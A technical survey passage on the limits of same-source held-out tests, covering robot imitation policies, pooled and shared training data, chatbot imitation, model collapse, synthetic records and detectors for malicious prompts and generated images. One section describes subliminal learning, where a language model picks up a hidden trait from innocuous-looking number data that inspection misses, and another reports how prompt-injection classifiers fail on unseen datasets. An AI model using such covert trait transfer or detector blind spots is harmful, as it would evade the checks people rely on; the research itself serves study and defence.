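| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among checkpoints with equal data | Rollouts in which the arm never started |
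|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

Policies with lower hold-out error succeeded more often, but the correlation was only about as strong as one would expect from differences in the number of demonstrations. A developer who already knew that one policy was trained on 12 demonstrations and another on 200 would have learned almost nothing more from their hold-out errors. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds, the correlations between error and success were weak, and none was statistically significant.

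That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over ten rollouts has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so noise could hide a real relationship between hold-out error and success. But SmolVLA's seeds differed by more than chance would explain. Of the four trained on 200 demonstrations, one started the arm in two of its ten rollouts and another in all ten, while their hold-out errors differed by about 1%.

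Comparisons between policy families were misleading. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. With only five rows, a random ordering would give a positive correlation this strong about one time in 24. The errors also cover different lengths of time. Cowling measured error over the steps each policy carries out before predicting again, which is 100 for ACT and 24 for Diffusion Policy, and predictions get worse further into the future.

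SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both use 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all the difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. When the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the operator always moved eventually. During the idle moments at the start of a recording, the correct action is to stay still, so a policy prone to freezing scores well on those frames. The held-out demonstrations average 535 frames each, and only a few show the change from rest to movement. A policy can get those few wrong while barely raising its average error, and then fail the whole task. This is close to the worst case of the quadratic bound, in which a single mistake at the first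 step ruins the run.

The results of trimming the recordings support this explanation. Across four matched pairs of models, trimming raised Diffusion Policy's successes from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, while its hold-out scores became slightly worse. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because trimming also removed frames from the hold-out, but nothing in them predicted the improvement. Cowling also ran the rollouts in a dimmer room than the recordings were made in. In brighter light, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. So part of the failure came from an ordinary covariate shift, which the hold-out also couldn't reveal because it was recorded in the original light.

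SmolVLA's hold-out error correlated strongly with success among rollouts in which the arm started moving (−0.81), and only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18). However, hold-out error followed the number of demonstrations almost perfectly in every family, so the number of demonstrations might have predicted success in these rollouts about as well.

The loss that a policy minimises can be a worse guide than its action error. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to remove random noise from demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do this, not the error of the final action. During training, their hold-out loss rose to between two and five times its starting value, while their action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. A developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have stopped a tenth of the way through training, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at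 the end. Video PreTraining's losses conflicted similarly. Cowling had rollouts only for the final checkpoints, so his data don't show whether success kept improving as the action error fell.

Cowling worked alone, with one arm and one task, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to other robots. The frozen arm is a stronger result because its cause is clear and the missing evidence is easy to identify. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second, but he hasn't yet tested this. Someone also has to notice a failure before they can design a check like this for it.

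### Other scores on held-out demonstrations

Cowling cites two earlier signs of the problem. In the 2021 robomimic study, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one. In a 2024 experiment by a member of the LeRobot community, ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by only 2%.

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, looked for a better way to predict success from held-out demonstrations. They trained 281 policies to move a network cable's connector from one socket to another with a five-fingered hand, and ran about 1,700 trials on the robot. None of the 67 measures they computed from held-out demonstrations predicted success across different types of policy, and none predicted how often the hand would pick up the connector. They suggest that grasps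 fail at first contact, which a replayed recording can't reproduce.

Five measures predicted insertion success among 21 checkpoints of one type of policy, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80. All five reflect how short, direct and smooth the predicted movement is, and they agree so closely that they amount to one measure. For the same checkpoints, the correlation between validation loss and success was +0.08. The link between smooth predictions and success is plausible because jittery predictions make the hand hover and miss the socket. However, Abbas and colleagues identified the measure and evaluated it on the same 21 checkpoints. They corrected for having tried many measures, but testing the measure on new policies would be more convincing.

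Some of these measures, such as the length of the predicted path, don't use the demonstrator's actions, so a developer could calculate them on unlabelled recordings. They can't be used alone, because a policy that predicted no movement would have the shortest possible path.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, computed the usual action error only over the moments that decide whether a task succeeds. When a gripper moves a bottle, many routes through the air are equally good, but a small error at the bottle's neck can cause a miss. The movement through the air takes up most of the recording, so it contributes most of the average error. Huang and colleagues had an AI agent watch each demonstration and mark the critical moments, such as grasping or inserting. They also smoothed the predictions as the robot would and allowed for small differences in timing.

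Across 27 policies tested in simulation, the rank correlation with success was −0.61 for ordinary error and −0.87 for the new score. Marking the critical moments was the most important change and gave −0.78 by itself. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 points below that of the best policy, which had the best new score. Ordinary error was especially misleading among five policies trained on different amounts of data, where its correlation with success was +0.90, meaning that policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. In Cowling's experiment more data reliably lowered the error, so the effect of more data on error depends on the task and the system.

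On real robots, Huang and colleagues compared four policies for each of four tasks. The new score ranked them perfectly in several tests, but a random ranking of four policies would be perfect one time in 24. The results were less consistent for folding towels and unplugging a cable, where different operators had recorded the training and validation data. When the robot unplugged a cable in new surroundings, policies with lower error on either score tended to perform worse. A policy can score worse because it doesn't share the second operator's habits, even if its own method works just as well. So a hold-out recorded by new people to avoid a same-source test may measure differences in style that don't matter in use.

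### Testing in a simulator

A simulator avoids this dependence on demonstrated actions, because it lets the policy act and then checks whether the task succeeded. It can reveal compounding mistakes and arms that freeze, and it can run thousands of trials without anyone resetting the objects. According to Huang and colleagues, results from a simulated test called SIMPLER correlate strongly with real performance across various policies. To achieve this, its developers carefully tuned the simulator's physical settings and processed its images to look more like the real camera's. Huang and colleagues add that extending a simulation to new tasks takes time and expertise.

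Success in simulation is only a proxy for success on a robot. Huang and colleagues' score predicts simulated success, with a correlation of −0.87 across 27 policies, but they have much less evidence for real robots. Simulated tasks may also be too easy. Swamy and colleagues note that standard simulated benchmarks give the policy all the relevant information, which helps behaviour cloning match the demonstrator, whereas a real robot often lacks information that its demonstrator had.

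A test in the simulator that produced the training data is still a same-source test, so it can't reveal the simulator's own errors, such as the wrong friction in the hammering experiment.

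## Experiments on data that is pooled or passed on

Developers often train on data that someone else produced for another purpose, such as a weaker operator's demonstrations, a robot's attempts at a different task, or a chatbot's answers. They often can't tell from the data alone whether it will help or harm, so it matters a lot which tests they can run.

### Adding weaker demonstrations to an expert's

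Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, consider a developer who has a few demonstrations by an expert and many cheaper ones by a weaker demonstrator. The developer can apply behavioural cloning to the expert's demonstrations alone or to both sets combined.

Let N be the total number of runs, η the expert's share of them, K the number of possible situations and T the number of steps in a run. Ignoring constants, the bound on how much less reward the policy earns than the expert is

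KT² / (ηN)

for cloning the expert alone, and

(1 − η) × (expert's reward − weaker demonstrator's reward) + KT² ln(N) / N

for cloning the pool. Suppose there are 10 expert runs and 990 weaker ones, and the weaker demonstrator earns 20 points less. Pooling makes the term with T² about 14 times smaller, but it adds a bias of 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 points, which more weaker runs can't remove.

The bound is a worst case, but Li, Xu and colleagues construct a task where the loss reaches this size. In the simplest version of their idea, the expert always chooses an action with a reward of 1, and the other demonstrator always chooses one with a reward of 0. If the expert supplied a tenth of the pool, a policy that copies the pool's mixture picks the wrong action 90% of the time. Testing on held-out data from the pool would not reveal the failure, because no policy can predict the pool's actions better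 than one that reproduces the mixture.

Their remedy is to give more weight to examples that resemble the expert's. They train a classifier to distinguish the expert's examples from the pool. If it gives an example a probability c of being the expert's, that example gets the weight

w = c / (1 − c)

in behaviour cloning. For an ideal classifier, w is the density ratio between the expert's data and the pool. An action that makes up 10% of the expert's examples and 2% of the pool gets c = 10/12 and therefore w = 5.

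The classifier has to generalise, because if it only memorises, it gives zero weight to every good example found only in the weaker data, and the method becomes identical to cloning the expert. A more favourable theorem assumes that the classifier can use features that separate expert-like examples from the rest. The bias then disappears, and N_S additional runs are equivalent to N_S/μ expert runs. To define μ, divide how often the expert reaches a situation and takes the expert's action there by how often the other demonstrator does the same; μ is the largest such ratio across situations. With μ = 5, the 990 weaker runs would be equivalent to 198 expert runs.

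Li, Xu and colleagues tested the three approaches on simulated robots, Atari games and picture classification:

| Task and additional data | Expert data alone | Pool | Weighted pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four robots, the expert's own training history | 38% | 92% | 94% |
| Four robots, partly corrupted expert runs | 38% | 35% | 69% |
| Five games, earlier parts of the expert's training history | 32% | 50% | 50% |
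| Five games, corrupted actions | 32% | 27% | 36% |
| Pictures in five other styles | 84.1% | 83.6% | 85.2% |

For robots and games, 0% is the score of random actions and 100% is the expert's. The picture scores are classification accuracy.

The robots' expert data was a single run. The partly corrupted set contained ten more clean expert runs and five with random actions. Training on the pooled data gave slightly worse results on average than training on the single run, even though the pool had eleven good runs. Pooling greatly improved the results for two of the robots, but it cut a hopping robot's return from 2,468 to 558 and a walking robot's from 1,738 to 518.

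In the picture experiment, the expert data might be photographs, with sketches and paintings of the same ten kinds of object as the additional data. This is close to a pure covariate shift, and pooling lowered the score by only half a point on average. Wrong actions did more damage on some robots, which fits the theory, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Running the policies, or testing them on pictures in the expert's style, revealed the harm in each case. A recipient without any trusted expert data could neither run that picture test nor train the classifier.

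### Sharing recordings between tasks

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed set of recordings, but each step has a reward, a number that scores it. The policy tries to earn as much reward as possible instead of copying the demonstrator. Estimates of how well an action would do are unreliable when the data rarely contains that action, so many methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. They maximise

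estimated return − α · D(π, β),

where β is the mixture of actions in the recordings, D measures how far the policy π departs from it, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Adding recordings reduces sampling error but also changes β. In the guarantee for these methods, the sampling term is proportional to the average of sqrt(D/n), where n is the number of recordings of a situation. Suppose a situation has 100 recordings and D = 3. Adding 900 more lowers sqrt(D/n) for that situation if D stays below 30 and raises it if D rises above 30. The guarantee's baseline is the return of the recorded behaviour, so poor recordings also lower the baseline.

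In *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested this on a simulated two-legged robot with three tasks: running forward, running backward and jumping. They recalculated the reward of every recorded step for each task, then trained with and without the other tasks' recordings. D is the divergence between the policy trained without sharing and the recorded behaviour.

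| Recordings | Average return, own data | Average return, all data | D, own data | D, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early training history for every task | 1,300 | 1,113 | 3.9 | 13.0 |
| A mediocre policy for every task | 285 | 748 | 5.5 | 14.4 |
| Expert jumping, weaker running | 927 | 781 | 2.2 | 15.8 |

In the last case, sharing improved both kinds of running but cut the return for jumping from 1,575 to 885. About 141,000 steps of running far outnumbered the 5,000 steps of expert jumping. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to the greater divergence. But divergence rose by about 9 in each of the first two cases, and returns fell in one and more than doubled in the other. A recipient who measured only the shift could not have told which of those two to accept, whereas running the policies in the simulator showed the difference.

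Their algorithm, conservative data sharing, chooses which steps to share:

1. Recalculate the reward of other tasks' recordings for the task at hand.
2. Estimate each step's long-term reward, with a penalty for actions that depart from the recorded behaviour.
3. Add a step only if its estimate exceeds a chosen quantile of the estimates for the task's own recordings.
4. Improve the policy on the enlarged dataset and repeat.

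On the mixed recordings, the algorithm raised the average return to 1,014. The return for jumping recovered to 1,418, still below the 1,575 without sharing, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The gains were clearer when a simulated arm opened and closed doors and drawers. It succeeded 33% of the time without sharing, 59% with everything shared and 70% with the algorithm. On ten tasks that involved lifting and placing objects using camera images, the success rates were 61%, 66% and 75%, in the same order.

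A stricter version that shared only steps that reduced the shift reached just 49% on the doors and drawers. Some shift is worth accepting in return for more data or better behaviour. Both versions require that the recipient's correct reward can be calculated for any recorded step and that every task has the same physics.

### Giving unlabelled recordings zero reward

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, zero, even if it belonged to a successful attempt. This removed the need to calculate rewards.

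The false rewards do little harm if they affect all actions equally. Suppose a good action earns 1 and a poor one earns 0.5, and only a tenth of the recordings of each have labels. If the rest are given a reward of zero, the averages become 0.1 and 0.05, so the good action still ranks higher. But if all the unlabelled recordings show the good action, its average is still 0.1 while the poor action's is 0.5, so the poor action ranks higher.

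The paper's bound has one term for this reward bias and another for sampling error. The bias term grows in proportion to the length of the task and the sampling error term grows with the square of the length, so on long tasks a large unlabelled dataset can reduce sampling error by more than it adds in bias. Good unlabelled recordings also improve the behaviour that the policy has to stay close to, even when their rewards are wrong.

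Yu and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot on 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. In the selective version, the 2021 algorithm chose which unlabelled steps to use. The last column shows the results of training on all the data with true rewards.

| Labelled steps | Unlabelled steps | Labelled only | Zero reward | Zero reward, selective | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
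| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Giving the added steps zero reward helped in five of the seven cases and hurt in two, apparently for different reasons. When Yu and colleagues added medium steps to expert ones, the score fell by about 12 points, although their text counts this case as an improvement. True rewards gave almost the same score, so the false rewards can't be the main cause. More probably, a million mediocre steps pulled the policy towards mediocre behaviour. When they added random steps to medium ones, true rewards raised the score by 10 points and zero rewards lowered it by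 19, so the false rewards caused that loss. Adding only selected steps avoided the loss in both cases.

A more obvious approach is to train a model to predict the missing rewards, much as a labeller infers missing actions. In a simulated maze, the policy scored 17.2 when trained on the labelled data alone, 0 when the missing rewards were predicted, and 82.7 when they were set to zero. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor had too few labels to generalise. They also point out that training favours actions whose rewards the predictor overestimates, whereas zero is never an overestimate if no true reward is negative.

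In one diagnostic, about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task and therefore had the wrong reward. Anyone judging the method by its labels would have rejected it, even though it produced good policies.

### Imitating a chatbot

A chatbot's answers can also serve as demonstrations. In 2023, several projects trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that these models nearly matched ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested those claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The models they used are now long outdated, but the disagreement between their tests is still instructive.

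"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes models of up to 13 billion parameters trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and on other ChatGPT answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

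Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, gave a different picture:

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples similar to the benchmark's | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on varied conversations also didn't improve performance in coding or on a broad test of knowledge. Adding more conversations didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

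The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list in its answer, the base model also used one in 13% of cases before training and 81% afterwards. A second answer from ChatGPT used one in 83% of cases. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Workers without expertise or much time could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

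Part of the fall on Natural Questions may come from the format. The benchmark requires an exact match, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks. But the format wouldn't explain why the ratings were so high while other abilities failed to improve. The 6,000 targeted examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, which suggests that the varied conversations covered such questions poorly.

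### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Data may pass on something that a recipient can't see even by reading every example. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which one language model, the teacher, is instructed to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then generates unrelated material, such as continuations of the sequence "845, 778, 982". After training on this material, a second model, the student, sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and gives answers such as "Purrfect!"

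Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model. The effect showed up in the student's answers to questions about animals. Searching the numbers for words about cats would miss it, and so would testing the student on held-out number sequences, which measures only how well it continues numbers. A recipient can look for such effects by comparing a model's answers before and after training, but will find them only if somebody thinks of the right questions.

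The cause of subliminal learning is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. If this is right, the risk depends on the recipient's training method as well as on the data. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the GPT models, and the paper concentrates on models with public weights.

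### Training on the output of earlier models

Small errors can add up when each model learns from the output of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained such chains and found that the models first lost rare cases and eventually produced output that barely resembled the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers usually keep their old data. When they added each model's output to all the earlier data instead of replacing that data, the error stayed bounded.

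A simple calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose each model estimates the average of a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 from 100 examples. The first estimate will typically be off by 0.1. If every later model sees only 100 new examples generated around its predecessor's estimate, the independent errors add up, and after 100 generations the estimate is typically off by

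sqrt(100 × 0.1²) = 1.

If the developers keep all the data, the k-th batch contributes only 1/k of its own error to the average. The typical error then stays below

0.1 × sqrt(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 0.13.

A same-source test would miss the drift in the first case. Each model is about 0.1 away from the generator of its own training data, so the model in generation 100 would appear as accurate as the one in generation 1. Comparing the generation 100 model with the original data would reveal the error of 1.

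Keeping old data is a weaker defence against bias. If every generated batch were also 0.1 too high, the estimate after 100 generations would be 9.9 too high with replacement and 0.42 too high with accumulation. The second figure would keep growing, but more and more slowly. The result for a real dataset therefore depends on what its owners keep and on whether the generators' errors tend in the same direction.

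### What a publisher of synthetic data can verify

A hospital or bank may publish synthetic records because it can't share its real ones. The recipient then can't compare the two, so the publisher has to. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, examine what such a comparison can establish. For an analysis f, real records S and synthetic records S̃, the publisher calculates

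|f(S) − f(S̃)|.

A small difference is good evidence for that analysis, but generally not for others. A common check compares how often each combination of two attributes occurs in the real and synthetic records. Suppose that half of the patients take a drug, half carry a gene variant, and the two are unrelated. Patients recover if they have exactly one of the two. For any two of the three attributes, each of the four combinations occurs in 25% of records. Synthetic records made from three independent coin tosses have the same percentages, so they would pass the check. But the drug and the gene variant together predict recovery perfectly in the real records and not at all in the synthetic ones.

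A publisher who knew every analysis that recipients would run could test them all, but could then publish the results instead of the data. Mathematical shortcuts can avoid some of this testing. For logistic regression, a standard method of predicting yes/no outcomes, differences in such simple percentages limit how far the model's loss can differ between the two datasets. Other methods generate records guaranteed to preserve a fixed set of statistics. The US Census Bureau similarly designed records for its 2020 census to support specified uses, such as drawing electoral districts.

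A publisher cannot guarantee accurate answers to every question about a dataset and still protect the privacy of the people in it. An attacker can reconstruct private information about most of them from sufficiently accurate answers to a number of questions proportional to the number of people. This holds even if every published record is artificial.

Researchers have also proposed adding synthetic patients to clinical trials that recruited too few real ones. Suppose a trial has 100 real patients, and a model trained on them generates 900 more. The standard formula for 1,000 independent patients gives a margin of error about a third as wide as the one for 100, although the trial still has data from only 100 people. Researchers can't use a test set to check whether the estimated treatment effect has improved, because the true effect is unknown. Kulynych and colleagues recommend estimators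 that use real measurements to correct for the synthetic ones, but these exist only for certain kinds of estimate.

### A hospital that lacks the data to check

A developer who adds synthetic data to a training set can in principle test whether it helps, but needs data from the place where the model will be used. Kulynych and colleagues describe a hospital that has few records for training a model to predict patients' outcomes, so it adds synthetic examples from a generator trained elsewhere. The model improves in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the hospital's own data for testing. The hospital then deploys the model in another clinical setting with different patients, where the synthetic data may not help or may make the predictions worse.

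Invented numbers show how a loss could arise:

| Patients | Share at hospital A | Share at hospital B | Error without synthetic data | Error with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 90% | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 70% | 20% | 26% |

The overall error falls from 11% to 9.8% at hospital A, which developed the model, but rises from 17% to 20.6% at hospital B. Hospital A could discover this by reporting the error for each age group separately, if it had enough older patients and somebody suspected that age mattered. Separate reporting would not help if hospital B treated a condition that never occurred at hospital A.

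Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. Hospital A added synthetic data because it lacked records of patients like those at hospital B, and without such records it can't measure whether the synthetic data helped those patients. It can't use synthetic records for the test either, because it doesn't know whether they resemble the records of hospital B's patients.

Whether synthetic data helps depends partly on its source. A generator trained only on hospital A's records adds no information about hospital B, although its output may make the model's predictions slightly more stable. An outside source may add information about hospital B. Kulynych and colleagues cite a medical imaging study by Ktena and colleagues in which the generator's training data included unlabelled images from the deployment setting. Adding the generated images to the training data made classifiers more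 accurate at new clinical sites. Measuring that improvement requires labelled images from the target population, which a hospital using the method may not have.

The circle is easiest to break when there are enough labelled cases for testing but too few for training. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that testing may need only hundreds of cases where training would need thousands. Suppose hospital B supplies 500 randomly chosen patients with known outcomes, and for 10% of them one model is right and the other is wrong. Testing both models on these patients gives a 95% margin of about 2.8 percentage points on the difference between their error rates, so the test would probably detect the increase of 3.6 points. With 50 patients the margin would be 8.7 points, too wide to distinguish that increase from an improvement.

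## Tests on withheld sources and in the field

A developer can measure part of what a same-source test misses by scoring the same system on held-out data from its training sources and on data from a source not used in training. If the error is 2% on the held-out data and 14% on the new source, the same-source test understates the error on that source by 12 percentage points. The gap might be larger or smaller for another source.

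The 12-point increase in error can have two causes. The system was not trained on the new source, and that source may also be harder, even for a system trained on it. Testing a comparable system that was trained on the new source helps to separate the two. If its error there is 6%, about 8 of the 12 points come from the missing training data and 4 from difficulty.

The same calculation can be done for an imitation system, the video-game labeller of Choi and colleagues. Its accuracy on key presses was about 25 points lower in *Battlefield 6*, which was not in its training data, than in games that were. A second labeller, trained on *Battlefield 6*, scored about 14 points higher on that game than the first. About 14 points of the drop therefore came from the lack of training on the game, and the other 11 from the game being harder to label. This split is rough because the first labeller was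 trained on many games and the second on only one.

Most tests on withheld sources evaluate classifiers rather than policies. A classifier's answers don't affect its later inputs, so these tests don't measure the shift that a policy causes by acting.

### Withholding whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are inputs written to make a language model misbehave. The data were 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two datasets that used identical system prompts. For each of the resulting 17, Fomin trained a classifier on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out.

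The main score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For classifiers built on one language model, the results were:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation within the datasets | 0.996 |
| Official hold-outs of six datasets | 0.997 |
| Whole datasets withheld | 0.912 |

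Ranking a pair wrongly was more than 20 times as likely when the dataset was new. Across classifiers built on four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on the withheld datasets than in cross-validation.

One probable reason is that six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Recognising the dataset improves scores on held-out prompts from the same datasets but doesn't help with a dataset the classifier has never seen. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts.

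To account for a dataset's difficulty, Fomin tests the same dataset twice, once with other examples from it in the training data and once with the whole dataset withheld from training. One dataset consists entirely of harmless emails from the company Enron. When other Enron emails were in the training data, the classifier accepted 99.2% of 4,000 held-out emails. When the whole dataset was withheld, it accepted 82.6% of 10,000, so false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Across the six datasets with official hold-outs, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 25.4 points. The comparison isn't exact because the two scores for each dataset come from different samples of it.

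The pooled AUC may exaggerate the loss because it is based on ranking all the prompts together, using scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse. A single classifier in use wouldn't have this problem.

The test gives only a rough estimate of how the classifier will do on new sources, because it has only 17 datasets. Accuracy on the withheld datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with an average of 80.6% and a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the datasets were a random sample of the sources a classifier is used on, the 95% margin on that average would be about 8 points, and accuracy on any one new source could easily be 16 points away from it. By Hoeffding's inequality, 105,000 independent prompts would give a margin of 0.4 points on overall accuracy, but that margin would not apply to new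 sources.

The datasets aren't a random sample, because Fomin chose them from what was publicly available. Fomin warns that the test understates the gap if the datasets were made by similar methods, and that it can err in either direction if they don't resemble real traffic. Results for one system may also be a poor guide to another. On one withheld dataset, a classifier built on one language model caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts, and a classifier built on another caught none.

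### Detecting images from a new generator

In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) kept the subject matter the same and changed only the image generator. They used three generators released in late 2025 to make 60,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and trained 17 networks to distinguish these from real photographs of the same ten kinds. One test used 10,000 photographs and 10,000 new pictures from the same three generators. The other used the same photographs and 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a generator not used in training. They built the prompts for all four generators in the same way.

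Accuracy was between 97.3% and 99.9% with the familiar generators and between 79.2% and 96.1% with the new one. Every network lost accuracy, by between 3.8 and 18.2 points. Since the photographs were the same in both tests, all of the loss came from generated pictures that the networks classified as real. The network with the largest loss detected 94.7% of the familiar generators' pictures but only 58.4% of the new generator's.

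Yet this network still gave nearly all the new generator's pictures higher scores than the photographs, with an AUC of 0.9988. Many of those scores, however, fell below the cutoff for calling a picture generated. Khan and colleagues conclude that the network kept most of its ability to separate the two kinds of picture, but that the cutoff transferred badly.

The AUC shows how much a better cutoff could recover. Suppose the developer lowers the cutoff until 1% of photographs trigger a false alarm, and let t be the share of generated pictures that the network then catches. The AUC is the average, over all photographs, of the share of generated pictures that score higher. That share is at most t for the 1% of photographs above the cutoff and at most 1 for the rest, so

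AUC ≤ 0.01t + 0.99.

With an AUC of 0.9988, t is at least 0.88, so accuracy would be at least 93.5% instead of 79.2%. The developer could choose this cutoff using only photographs, without pictures from the new generator, provided the photographs in use resemble those in the test.

Results on one withheld generator can't show how well the networks would do on another. The withheld generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, is also older than the three in the training data, and a detector in use has to handle newer generators too. Khan and colleagues left it out of the main dataset partly because its pictures were of lower quality.

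A new generator is also only one of the things that can change. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, collected published results for detectors tested on new generators and on new subject matter. Three of the detectors had these accuracies:

| Detector | Three conventional benchmarks | 13 unseen generators | Unseen subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 70.6–89.1% | 77.2% | 71.2% |
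| SAFE | 95.5–96.0% | 88.4% | 58.6% |
| CoDA | 95.9–98.2% | 91.0% | 77.7% |

SAFE did much better than UnivFD on the conventional benchmarks and on unseen generators, but worse on unseen subject matter. A developer who had withheld only generators would have picked SAFE and missed this weakness. Re-digitising an image, for example by scanning a print of it, can also make detectors less accurate. On a benchmark of such changes, the detector DRCT was 89.6% accurate overall but 64.3% accurate on the re-digitised images.

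Jia and colleagues recommend judging a detector by its error in the worst relevant environment,

max over e of R(e),

where an environment e is a combination of generator, subject matter and processing, and R(e) is the detector's error there. By this standard SAFE's error in the table is 41.4%, from the unseen subject matter. The maximum still covers only the environments that somebody thought to test.

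### From generated pictures to photographs

For a developer who trains on synthetic data, the withheld source is often the real world. Odunlami and colleagues proved that a classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and nearly always wrong on real data, then tested this case with pictures of animals. They took 10,400 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with 1,300 for each of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A model wrote a description of every photograph. Three image generators turned all the descriptions into pictures, and a fourth, slower one did so for 1,000 of them, making 32,200 pictures in total.

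With the content matched in this way, the main difference between the two sets is how the generators draw. That difference was enough for a network to tell generated pictures from photographs with almost perfect accuracy, even though many of the generated pictures look like photographs to people.

They then tried to build the bad classifier from their theorem by training on generated pictures with correct labels and photographs with wrong ones. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on photographs. If the generators could produce everything in the photographs, the correct and wrong labels would conflict more as the number of generated pictures grew, and no classifier could fit both. The result therefore supports the view that the two kinds of picture hardly overlap.

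To see what ordinary training produces, Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated pictures with correct labels, then measured each network's error on new generated pictures and on photographs. The two errors were strongly correlated for each generator. For the generator with the strongest correlation, a straight line predicting real error from synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error (r² = 0.92).

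The real and synthetic errors can be very different even when the r² between them is high. If the real error were always 10 percentage points plus twice the synthetic error, r² would be 1, but a network with a synthetic error of 3% would have a real error of 16%. A developer could use the synthetic test to choose the better of two networks and still badly misjudge how well it will work.

The 90 networks also differed greatly in type, depth and width. A wide range of quality makes a strong correlation easier to get, so the correlation might be weaker among a few good candidates. With Cowling's robot arm, for instance, hold-out error predicted little among policies trained on equal amounts of data. Odunlami and colleagues themselves recommend real data for validation and model selection, because they consider synthetic error an unreliable stand-in for real performance.

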